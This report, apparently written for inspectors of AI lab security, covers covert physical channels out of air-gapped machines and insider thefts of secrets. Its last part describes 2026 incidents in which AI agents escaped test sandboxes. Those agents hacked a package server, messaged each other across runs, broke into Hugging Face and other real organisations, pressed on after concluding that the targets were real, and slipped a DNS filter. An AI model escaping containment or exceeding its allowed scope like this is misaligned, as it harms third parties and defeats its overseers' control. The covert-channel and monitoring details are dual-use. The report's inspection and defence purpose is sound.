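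Much of the later research comes from Mordechai Guri and his colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, who have sent data using fans, disk lights, vibrations and many other side effects of computing. *LED-it-GO* (2017) reports one of the faster optical results and surveys earlier ones. *RAMBO* (Guri, 2024) describes sending data by radio waves from memory chips, and *SmartAttack* (Guri, 2025) describes sending it by ultrasound to an infected smartwatch. *TEMPEST-LoRa* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a much longer range. The experiments used a type of commercial receiver that companies already use for sensors and tracking, so an attacker might not have to install one.

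*Turning GPU into an FM Radio*, by Xiao, Feng and Han, comes closest to AI hardware. It uses the magnetic field around GPUs, the chips on which most AI models run. The newest result, *SPECTER* (2026), is also among the slowest. Choi, Jung and Yoon signalled through the power supply of a USB port and recommend the method only for short secrets.

| Medium | Source | Published distance | Published rate | Needed besides malware on the isolated machine |
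|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | *LED-it-GO* | 40 cm | 1–8 bits per hour | A second infected computer alongside |
| USB power | Choi and colleagues | Contact or line of sight | 0.2–1 bit/s | Administrator rights; an attached phone or other device |
| Ultrasound | Guri, *SmartAttack* | About 6–9 m | 5–50 bit/s | A speaker; an infected smartwatch |
| Magnetic field of a GPU | Xiao and colleagues | Through 25 cm of concrete | 133 bit/s | A hidden sensor |
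| Radio from memory chips | Guri, *RAMBO* | 7 m at the low rate, 3 m at the high | 100–1,000 bit/s | A radio receiver |
| Disk light | *LED-it-GO* | Line of sight | Up to 4,000 bit/s | A camera or light sensor |
| Radio from a video cable | Sun and colleagues | Up to 87.5 m | Up to 21.6 kbit/s, though not at full distance | A video cable; a receiver in range |
| Radio from memory chips (BitJabber) | Sun and colleagues | Under 3 m | 100–300 kbit/s | A specialised radio receiver |

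These are the best figures from experiments that the researchers set up themselves. The smartwatch results, for instance, depended heavily on which way the wearer's wrist faced, and at the highest rate the signal often broke up beyond six metres. Xiao and colleagues tested three consumer graphics cards, but a rack in which dozens of chips draw current at once would produce much more background noise.

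Every row also assumes that the attacker has already done the hard part, which is getting software they control onto the isolated machine. *Visible-Spectrum Optical Covert Channels in Commodity Smart Lighting* (2026) describes a partial exception, a channel that uses network-controlled lamps and doesn't require tampering with the monitored computer. An inspector would therefore want the inventory to include networked light bulbs as well as servers.

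The attacker also needs to keep a receiver within range for the whole transmission without anyone noticing. Choi and colleagues note that their method can make charging symbols flicker, stop peripherals working and trigger notifications on the computer, so it would suit an unattended office better than a busy one.

### Has anyone used one?

When ESET published its 2021 survey, it knew of claims that real attacks had used covert physical channels, but nobody had published a peer-reviewed analysis of one. The most recent real case that Guri cites is malware that Kaspersky discovered in August 2023, which, like its predecessors, relied on infected USB drives.

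This absence of cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because a covert radio signal leaves no infected drive to find later and few sites listen for such signals. Even so, the lack of known cases may simply mean that an easier route keeps working. An attacker with malware on both sides of an air gap has little reason to use ultrasound if staff carry drives across the gap every day.

### Too slow for weights, fast enough for keys

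The smallest useful portion in the egress calculation, a quarter of the 4-bit copy of a 2-terabyte model, contains 10¹² bits. Guri's memory channel, at 1,000 bits per second, would take about 32 years to send that. The GPU channel would take nearly 240 years, and the heat channel, at 8 bits an hour, would take about 14 million years.

Nearly all the published channels are far too slow to move weights, but this is not a physical limit, and BitJabber is the exception. At 300,000 bits per second, it would move the small portion in about 39 days and the full model in about 20 months. Even for the small portion, the attacker would have to keep a receiver within three metres of the server for more than five weeks, and somebody who can do that could probably carry a drive out of the building instead.

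These channels matter more to an inspector when a lab claims a tighter limit on outgoing data. RAND's SL5 cap of 50 gigabytes a month averages about 150,000 bits per second, which is faster than every channel in the table except BitJabber. Under a cap like that, an attacker gains little by also sending data through a fan or a disk light. But RAND also gives the example of a server that releases only about 890 bits per second, and malware that could send another 1,000 by radio would more than double that rate.

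These channels are fast enough to leak encryption keys, however. A modern key is often 256 bits long. Guri's memory channel could send one in about a quarter of a second, the slowest smartwatch setting in under a minute, and the USB method in 4 to 21 minutes. Heat would take 32 hours at its best rate.

A stolen key can expose a large amount of data taken by another route. Someone who had copied an encrypted backup, or one of the encrypted drives that the SL5 draft prescribes for large transfers, could read any weights on it once they had the key. Labs can reduce this risk by keeping keys in hardware that uses them without releasing them, so malware on the server has no key to send. An inspector should ask where the keys are kept before spending money on radio measurements.

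### Agents and short messages

Testers deliberately put an AI agent on the isolated machine to run commands, so the agent does not face an attacker's usual obstacle of first getting code onto it. Some of the published methods also need few privileges. Xiao and colleagues' program ran as an ordinary user. Guri's radio channel worked from inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that many sandboxes use, with an error rate below 1 percent. A sandbox's software isolation therefore does not necessarily stop physical side effects.

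But an agent still needs a receiver for its message. A sealed-off agent with no accomplice would have to find a device already in the building that picks up the right kind of signal and passes it on, because it couldn't install one. No laboratory result in the table demonstrates anything close to this. An accomplice, or other infected equipment in the same room, is a more plausible worry.

If an inspector is checking a treaty or an agreement between rivals, the lab itself could be helping information leak. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) considers how to monitor everything that enters and leaves an AI cluster, and concludes that trying to prevent even single bits from leaking is "likely futile". It warns that a cluster could do forbidden computing in secret and signal only the result, which could be very short. It therefore recommends checking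 how the chips spend their time as well as what leaves the building. It treats the physical air gap as a separate requirement.

Messages can also travel inwards. *Talking to the Airgap* (2025) shows that a compromised embedded device (a small computer built into other equipment) can pick up radio commands even though it has no radio, microphone or camera. Radio passes through walls, so the sender can stay outside the secured area. Such a channel could carry new instructions to malware that otherwise couldn't receive any. Data centres contain many small controllers, for example in cooling and power equipment. Most research on air gaps covers only outgoing data, and an inspector who relies on it will probably check only for that.

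### How specialists check emissions

Crypto Museum, a website on the history of cipher equipment, lists four countermeasures: distance, shielding, filtering and masking. Distance means controlling a zone around the equipment, as the Signal Corps did. Shielding means enclosing a machine, room or building in metal. Filters remove signals that would otherwise escape along power and data cables, and masking hides the equipment's signals among others.

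Masking is the least convincing of these. Van Eck found that a room full of terminals did not hide an individual one, because each radiated most strongly at its own frequencies. A single server may be lost among thousands in a data centre, but van Eck's result is a good reason to measure this rather than assume it.

Governments have detailed test standards for this work. *Compromising Emanations Laboratory Test Requirements, Electromagnetics* (1992), a US standard from NSTISS, was marked "confidential". A released text has been online since 1999, but the emission limits are still secret. NATO's standard, SDIP-27, is also classified, but it is publicly described as having three levels, for an eavesdropper in the next room, about 20 metres away or about 100 metres away. A site with a large controlled zone can use less heavily protected equipment.

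Accreditation was equally closed when van Eck looked into it. A special committee supervised the American tests, and approved equipment went on a list of preferred products. The makers could not export these products or sell them to the public without government permission. People outside the US did not know the measurement methods or the requirements. A civilian auditor today has a similar difficulty, and a foreign treaty inspector would have a worse one, because the government whose lab is under inspection would issue the certificate.

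An inspector without access to the secret limits can run an open test. Van Eck proposed one in which the tester chooses a distance and the equipment passes if nobody can reconstruct the screen image from farther away. A similar test at a data centre could use the fence as the starting distance. The lab and the inspector would have to agree on what counts as reconstruction, and the result would depend on the quality of the receiver. But both sides could watch the measurement and repeat it.

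### What a certificate covers

A good result means that a particular machine or room, in a particular configuration, emitted less than a stated amount on the day of the test. It does not cover everything malware might do, because emissions depend on what the machine is doing. Van Eck found, for example, that a display radiated more strongly when it had more text on it. If the testers ran only normal workloads, they learned little about software designed to radiate as strongly as possible, so the inspector should ask which workloads they ran.

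A radio test also misses leaks through other media. Guri found that copper foil blocked the signal from the memory chips, but Xiao and colleagues got a signal out of a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that keeps radio waves in. Such enclosures block high-frequency radio well but are much worse at blocking slow magnetic fields. Sound, light and mains wiring need separate checks. A comparison by Choi and colleagues lists a power-line channel that reached 1,000 bits per second.

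Shielding a whole data centre would be awkward because of heat, which also put the Signal Corps off its sealed cipher machine. AI chips produce a lot of it, and air or water has to carry it out. Each pipe, vent and cable that passes through the shield can weaken it. Door seals wear, and technicians keep replacing failed machines with untested ones, so the measurement has to be repeated regularly and after significant changes. An inspector can compare the serial numbers in the last test report with those of the equipment now in the racks, which takes no radio expertise.

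Continuous monitoring would cover some of the time between tests. But Guri warns that software that watches for suspicious memory activity and instruments that scan the radio spectrum both raise many false alarms. Ultrasound detectors do too, because motion sensors and industrial machinery also produce ultrasound.

Removing parts is cheaper and easier to verify. A server without a speaker can't send the ultrasound that Guri's smartwatch received, and one without a video cable can't leak data by the longest-range method in the table. RAND already asks for some of these removals at SL4, and an inspector can check them by opening a random sample of servers. A ban on phones and smartwatches is harder to verify because people can bring them in when no inspector is there.

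## People with authorised access who took data out

Unlike Stuxnet's makers, an employee whose job involves reading the data starts inside the boundary. They can carry a copy out on a disc or on paper, or upload it to a personal account over a connection the employer allows for ordinary work. This doesn't damage the boundary, so testing it would give the same result before and after the theft.

People with authorised access have taken secrets out of US military and intelligence agencies several times since 2010, and official reviews describe what those agencies lacked. The AI industry's cases are newer and smaller.

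### Manning, Snowden and Teixeira

Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, had authorised access to SIPRNet, the secret-level network that agent.btz had infected in 2008. In early 2010 she copied hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables onto rewritable CDs and sent them to WikiLeaks. The Pentagon had banned USB drives because of agent.btz, but computers in her unit could still write to CDs. The Army arrested her that May, after a former hacker she had confided in online reported her to the authorities. Defense officials told the Senate in March 2011 that units in the field relied too heavily on removable media and that the military had little ability to spot unusual behaviour on its classified networks.

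Edward Snowden worked for contractors at the NSA's site in Hawaii, for a time as a system administrator with the extra permissions needed to run the computers. The NSA's classified networks were separate from the internet, but he took documents out on removable media. Newspapers began publishing them in June 2013. That December, officials told The New York Times that they might never know everything he had taken, because the Hawaii site lacked monitoring software that the NSA used elsewhere.

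Jack Teixeira had a top-secret clearance because he maintained computer systems at an Air National Guard base in Massachusetts. He posted intelligence in chat groups on Discord, a messaging service, at first as typed-out text and later as photographs of printed pages. He did this for months, until the pictures spread to larger sites and reporters noticed them in April 2023. In December 2023, the Air Force's inspector general found that colleagues had seen him looking at intelligence he had no need for, and that some people in his unit had deliberately not reported everything they knew. Night-shift staff could print large amounts without anyone checking.

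So the base had a warning from people before it had one from any computer, and the people did not pass it on.

### The CIA's loss of its hacking tools

In March 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it had a collection of the CIA's hacking tools, which became known as Vault 7. The CIA had not known they were missing. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee had stolen them in spring 2016, and called the theft the largest data loss in the agency's history. Juries convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA officer, in trials in 2022 and 2023 (MCAC, *Ex-CIA hacker who leaked secrets to WikiLeaks sentenced to 40 years*, 2024). His 40-year sentence covers espionage, computer hacking and child pornography crimes (Justice Department, *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*).

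The tools were on DevLAN, a software development network at the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence. The CIA ran systems like this outside the control of the people responsible for its main office network, partly for speed. The CIA had been an early leader in securing the main network, which had user activity monitoring, software that records what each person does. DevLAN did not have this monitoring, and the rules did not require it. A separate network does not get its owner's security tools unless someone installs them there too.

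The task force also found that users shared administrator passwords, there were no effective controls on removable media, and old data stayed available to users indefinitely. The centre had not divided most of its sensitive tools into compartments that only some staff could open. No single officer had the authority to make sure all the agency's systems were secure, so nobody was accountable when one was insecure.

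DevLAN "had been certified and accredited" and complied with every agency requirement in force at the time, so an inspector relying on paperwork would have found nothing wrong.

The task force could not determine how much data was taken. It estimated at least 180 gigabytes and as much as 34 terabytes. The low figure is 9 percent of the 2-terabyte example model, and the high figure is equal to 17 full copies. Even 180 gigabytes is more than a quarter of the 4-bit copy (125 gigabytes), which might be enough to be dangerous. A drive that writes 100 megabytes per second could copy 180 gigabytes in half an hour. A lab with records like DevLAN's could not tell its own board or an inspector whether a thief had taken a useless fragment or every model the lab had.

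Size may have protected the finished versions of the tools and their source code, though. These were in a folder called Gold, which the CIA task force believed with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have. One reason was that Gold ran to several terabytes, which made it harder to export. The folder was also better protected than the rest, and WikiLeaks had released older material when newer and more usable versions were in Gold. The task force admitted that it was making "educated assumptions" because monitoring was poor, so this is modest support for the idea that large files are hard to steal.

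It also wrote that if the thief had given the data to a foreign state instead of a publisher, the CIA might still not know. The Manning, Snowden and Teixeira leaks all came to light because somebody published the material or talked. A state that stole model weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret, so the known cases probably make insider theft look easier to discover than it is.

The task force's findings are public only because of the prosecution. Senator Ron Wyden got a redacted excerpt from the Justice Department after it became evidence in court, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

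### Ding and Google

Weights have leaked through people who had permission to hold them. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. Mistral, a French AI company, said in 2024 that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed version of an older model. Neither company had isolated those weights, since both had given them to outsiders. The better-documented cases at AI companies involve something other than weights.

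Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. During that time, he was negotiating to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founding another. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer. The trade secrets in the case concerned how to train and run large models and did not include model weights.

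A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government, but he let the theft counts stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). In October, MLex reported that Ding was appealing (*Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). That month, the US imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

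Google detected and reported the theft, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, but Ding was still able to upload documents for about eleven months. His personal account was on Google's own cloud service, so the uploads may have looked less suspicious than uploads to an outside server. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", so a more competent thief might have done more damage.

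### xAI's source code

In the summer of 2025 Xuechen Li, an engineer at xAI, accepted a job at its rival OpenAI. xAI accuses him of uploading its entire source code to a personal cloud account and then copying it to his own laptop. Source code may describe how to build and train a model, but it does not contain the trained weights.

xAI obtained a court order that barred Li from working at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its confidential material, and OpenAI withdrew the offer, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. By September there was also a criminal investigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

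xAI sued OpenAI as well. OpenAI's *Notice of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) argued that xAI never actually alleged a transfer of code to OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case for good in June 2026, finding that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to disclose anything or that its engineers knew he might have, as told in Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Her ruling was about OpenAI's conduct and leaves open what Li himself did.

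The law firm Beck Reed Riden points out that xAI would have faced a harder problem if the case had continued, because even if OpenAI had received the code, outsiders could not easily have traced its influence on a finished model. An inspector therefore can't count on detecting a theft by examining a competitor's later releases, and the evidence has to come from the lab that lost the data.

### Using Claude Mythos Preview without permission

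Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited it to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. A small group in a private online forum began using it the same day, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report. One member worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models, and the group reportedly got in with that person's credentials. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group also had to guess the model's location, and did so using information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

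Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration. Two weeks after the announcement, the group still had access, though it reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report" of access through a vendor's environment and had no indication that its own systems were affected. This wording suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic learned of the access from journalists.

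The group only used the model, and nobody has reported that it obtained the weights. Anthropic could presumably end the group's access by closing an account, whereas no lab can cut off access to a stolen copy. But for those two weeks the group could ask the model whatever Anthropic's filters allowed. An egress limit would not have helped, because it has to let the model's answers through.

David Lindner, security chief at software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the 40 or so approved companies probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen". He also said that China must already have breached the model, but his only evidence was how easily the forum had gotten in.

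### Why know-how can't be locked up in the same way

In September 2026 OpenAI found an audio recorder behind the television in one of its conference rooms, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the television's USB port. Prosecutors have charged one of its engineers with planting it. OpenAI said it had found no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

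A brief conversation can convey a training technique, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues pointed out in RAND's study of algorithmic insights. The technique is also recorded in code, documents and messages and known to researchers and executives, so no single bandwidth limit can contain it. The study lists 44 ways an attacker could obtain these insights. Experts consulted for the study rated human spying and weaknesses in staff and procedures as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Employees may also accidentally reveal ideas in a conference talk or over dinner.

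Ding's 2,000 pages would come to about 31 megabytes of text at the CIA task force's conversion rate between gigabytes and pages, and detailed diagrams would add to that. Even at about 890 bits per second, RAND's example of a very tight limit, the text alone would leak in a little over three days.

RAND proposes splitting up the knowledge so that few people know a whole technique and few machines hold all of it. This reduces what one insider can take, but an inspector couldn't confirm the split by tracing cables. A lab that claims to have "isolated" its training methods is using the word loosely.

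The problems of protecting models and protecting insights overlap somewhat, because someone with the weights can work out some of the techniques behind them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend that a lab protect the underlying models first, then add measures for insights.

### What an inspector could ask to see

An inspector can start with a list of everyone who can reach the weights. It should come straight from the system that grants access, because a list typed up for the visit shows only who the managers think has access. The inspector can compare the number of people on it with RAND's SL3 ceiling of 20 people who may copy the weights, then match the list against the payroll and ask about every account that does not belong to a current employee. At the CIA, this match would have failed immediately and revealed a weakness, because an account with a shared password does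 not identify a person. In the Mythos case, the inspector would have needed a list of people who could use the model, including the contractor's staff. If Anthropic could not have produced those names, the inspector would have learned of the weakness before the forum's members did.

Two-person approval means nobody can copy the weights or change their protection alone. After the Snowden leaks, the NSA's director told Congress that the agency was bringing in such a rule for system administrators. The Defense Department's inspector general later found that the NSA had introduced two-person access to its machine rooms, but staff did not consistently lock the server racks inside them.

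An approval record lists only the people who asked, so the inspector also needs a list of the copies actually made, to look for any that nobody approved. The inspector should also check the approval times, because a signature is little evidence of review if the second person agrees to every request within ten seconds. On DevLAN, one person with the shared passwords might have been able to both request and approve a copy. Requiring two signatures would have been impractical for Manning or Ding, because no organisation can demand them whenever an analyst opens a report or an engineer opens a design document. The rule suits weights much better, since hardly anyone needs a full copy in an ordinary week.

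Disabled ports are the easiest of these to check. An inspector can plug a blank drive into randomly chosen machines and see whether it works. Working controls on removable media would have obstructed Manning and Snowden, and perhaps the thief at the CIA. They would not have stopped Ding's uploads, the uploads xAI alleges, or Teixeira, who used a printer. The inspector should also check equipment other than computers, as the television at OpenAI suggests.

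Offboarding records show when a departing employee lost each kind of access and what the employer checked beforehand. Ding downloaded the files he had collected to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, but by then they had been in his personal account for months. xAI says that Li copied the code after he had accepted OpenAI's offer, when xAI may not have known he was leaving. The employer's check therefore has to cover large transfers from the several months before a resignation. An inspector can pick a few recent leavers and ask for evidence that the employer did this.

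Some people become a risk while still employed. According to MCAC, the prosecutor in Schulte's case said Schulte wanted revenge for the CIA's response to his earlier security breaches. Nextgov's *Ex-CIA officer and WikiLeaks source sentenced to 40 years for largest breach* (2024) reports that he had abused administrator privileges. The same records should also cover people who have changed jobs internally or received a warning. Offboarding would not have caught the Mythos access, because the contractor's employee had not left.

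The hardest people to watch are the administrators, who may be able to switch off the monitoring. When data was stolen from the CIA's DevLAN network in 2016, the agency took about a year to find out. An inspector should ask who receives alerts about an administrator's activity, and whether that person reports to the administrator's own manager. A trial would be better evidence than the answer. With the lab's permission, an administrator could copy a large harmless file late at night while the inspector times how long it takes anyone to ask about it.

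### Privacy and research speed

The CIA task force complained that the agency's medical, personnel, legal and security offices did not share what they knew, and so missed warning signs about individuals. A lab that acted on this criticism would combine health records, disciplinary files and computer logs for hundreds of people, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. Staff who know that their employer records everything may also be less willing to speak to an inspector. Giving an outside inspector copies of the combined records would spread the information further. Most checks need only job titles and code numbers, and the inspector can ask for a name only when an entry does not match.

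The burden on research is harder to estimate. The CIA's cyber centre had let security slip partly because it valued creativity and collaboration, as AI labs do. The task force accepted that running separate systems often served a valid purpose. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the two lowest levels of protection for insights in RAND's framework to require little beyond established good practice. The top two could require intensive vetting and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication, and some of these measures might need government help.

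Weights are easier to protect than insights, because the restrictions can focus on a few files and the people who handle them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a lab that protects its weights to the fourth level and its insights only to the second. Most researchers there could keep working much as they do now, unless they needed a copy of the weights.

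## AI test environments that turned out to be connected

Several times in 2026, AI agents reached the internet from environments that OpenAI or Anthropic believed were isolated from it. Some then broke into real organisations' systems. Each time, someone had made a specific claim about the isolation beforehand, and the companies have since published what was actually true, who discovered it and how long that took. Neither company reported stolen weights.

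### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In early summer, OpenAI was using a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and use security flaws. It had switched off the filters that stop its public models from attacking systems, to see what the models could do without them. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet connection and got the software packages they needed from an internal OpenAI server running a product called Artifactory. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described this arrangement as "a highly isolated environment".

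OpenAI had intended this. But the package server had its own internet connection for fetching packages, and the agents found flaws that let them use it to contact other addresses. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives the dates.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| By 26 May | Reached the internet through the package server | Around this time, an internal team saw disallowed internet access |
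| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on the server | Responders followed an alert to the evaluation and let it continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it crashed | Responders found the compromise and took the server offline |
| 6–7 July | Tried to reach outside addresses and failed | Staff rebuilt the server and resumed the evaluations |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | No response recorded |
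| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets | No response recorded |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led staff to stop the evaluation |
| 20–21 July | | Staff linked the agents to the break-in, told Hugging Face and went public |

The agents had first reached the internet 54 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. Staff had already seen evidence of trouble in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that what the internal team saw in May was not apparent to the leaders who handled the July compromise. Davis-Besse had a similar gap in knowledge between its IT staff and its engineers.

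The agents' isolation from one another had failed even earlier. They were working on separate tasks and were supposed to have no contact, but on 12 May one of them left a note on the package server asking for a missing file. Others replied, and the server became a message board. At first this required no break-in, because OpenAI had given the agents a shared login that let them write files. An inspector who tested only for internet access that week could have found nothing wrong, even though the runs were no longer separate.

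After the crash, responders removed the shared login from new research workloads, blocked the flaw they knew about and rebuilt the server. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 00:06 UTC on 8 July an agent had opened a public web page. An inspector who visited on 7 July would have seen a rebuilt server, the known flaw blocked and an incident file. But the sandbox could still reach a server with internet access, so one more unknown flaw was enough to let the agent get online.

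OpenAI's agents were looking for the answers to their test tasks. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its own agents were involved until 20 July.

OpenAI says it had "tested and validated" the sandbox beforehand. There is no particular reason to doubt this, because the agents used flaws that even the product's maker did not know about. The agents apparently had more skill and time than the testers.

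OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had introduced by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. OpenAI already used such monitors elsewhere but had not switched them on for these evaluations.

A simpler check might have worked in May. A package server has a fairly short list of legitimate destinations, so anyone who compared that list with the addresses it was contacting would probably have noticed the extra ones. Traffic volume would have been a less useful clue, because package servers download large files all day. The 731-megabyte file that an agent pulled through the server on 12 July may not have looked unusual.

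### OpenAI's explanation and its critics

OpenAI called the incident an outlier, caused by an unlikely combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Its figures support part of this. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents apparently looked for other routes when they got stuck. This explains why they tried so hard to get past the boundary, but the connection already existed before they tried.

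OpenAI also found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT product could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. That is reassuring for customers, but it helps little with tests that deliberately leave out such protections and rely on the sandbox alone to contain the model.

Critics mostly objected to how little OpenAI had published. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wanted "far more details" so that others could learn from the case. By the end of July, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its original post (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it would publish more after a thorough internal review.

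The critics had a point, because the July post mentioned neither the internet access in May nor the compromise on 5 July, so a reader would have thought the sandbox had failed once. The earlier dates, which came out five weeks later, are the ones an inspector would most want because they show that staff had resumed the tests after a known breach. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but most of the timeline still relies on OpenAI's own account.

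### Anthropic and Irregular

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing its records of 141,006 test runs and stopped its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them.

All three involved an environment belonging to Irregular, a company that tests AI models for several labs. The agents had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In its prompt, Anthropic told its model, Claude, that this was a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online. The prompt is good evidence that Anthropic believed the environment was isolated, but it doesn't show how Irregular had set up the machines.

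In one test, the fictional company happened to share its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In a third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the company was real and stopped.

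For about three months, neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew of the connection. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

The transcripts contained evidence of the open connection while the tests were still running. In all four Opus runs, Claude eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be an attack if this were the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. Anthropic generally ran automated reviews after the fact, and on only a sample of transcripts.

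Anthropic lists several measures that could have revealed the problem sooner, including validating every internet path before the exercise started, monitoring the runs live and reading more of the transcripts or network logs. Someone could have checked the internet paths in minutes by trying to open an outside web page from each machine in the exercise. The test would need to cover the target machines as well as the one where the agent starts, because Anthropic says the misconfiguration affected machines that Claude accessed during the evaluation.

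On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had also attacked a real website from the same environment. OpenAI (2026) gives the same cause, a misconfiguration, and this website also shared its name with a fictional target. An inspector who examined only the labs' own buildings would have missed a single fault that made at least two labs' claims false.

Hugging Face's announcement helped OpenAI identify its agents, and OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review. The fault at Irregular had nothing to do with Hugging Face, and the connection might have stayed open much longer without this chain of events.

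In July Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). It contrasted them with OpenAI's case because Claude had used an open path, while OpenAI's models had exploited a new vulnerability. A month later Anthropic also blamed the model's motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The difference between the two cases is relevant to judging the models' behaviour, but the open path was the more basic failure of isolation, because using it took no skill and a simple test would have found it.

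### The UK AI Security Institute's case

A case that became public on 4 August was a different kind of failure, because the internet access was deliberate. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, started an evaluation on 25 July with internet access switched on so that the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. The prompt specified which simulated networks the agents were allowed to attack, but not what they were allowed to do on the internet.

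The institute counted 19 events in which agents went beyond the test's scope. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which among other things reused a login token that another lab's agent had left in public view. Anthropic said Claude Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions. The institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the start, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

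Nobody had claimed that these agents were cut off from the internet. A network test would have found a working connection, and an inspector would have seen it on the list of declared paths. The failure was in a rule about how to use the connection, which the prompt stated incompletely. To tell this case from Irregular's, an inspector needs a list that the tester wrote before the evaluation, because anyone can say after an incident that the internet access was deliberate.

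### OpenAI's incident of 20 September

On 20 September a research model that OpenAI was training got limited internet access from an environment that was supposed to have none. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), citing OpenAI's incident report, attributes this to a gap in the filtering of DNS, the directory service computers use to look up internet addresses. *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* (程, 2026) reports that the model used the gap to contact an outside chatbot.

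Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown then failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, its second such pause of the year. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) concluded that the security upgrades after the Hugging Face attack had been insufficient.

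That is fair about the boundary, since OpenAI had described those upgrades only 25 days earlier. But detection time had fallen from 54 days to 15 minutes, and the weak point was now the stop mechanism. An inspector can test a stop mechanism by having staff set off the alarm on a harmless run and timing how long the run continues. If OpenAI had done this under realistic conditions before September, it might have found the fault without an escape.

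凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026) is about the September incident, which OpenAI had described again in a general report on risk management. It should not count as a further failure, although some headlines in November made it look as if another model had escaped.

### Different causes call for different checks

Although a lab can't list its unknown flaws, an inspector can ask what an attacker would gain from one. For each declared path, the inspector assumes that an agent has taken full control of the system at the other end and asks what it could reach from there. An agent in control of OpenAI's package server could reach the internet, which an engineer with an accurate network diagram could have pointed out in April.

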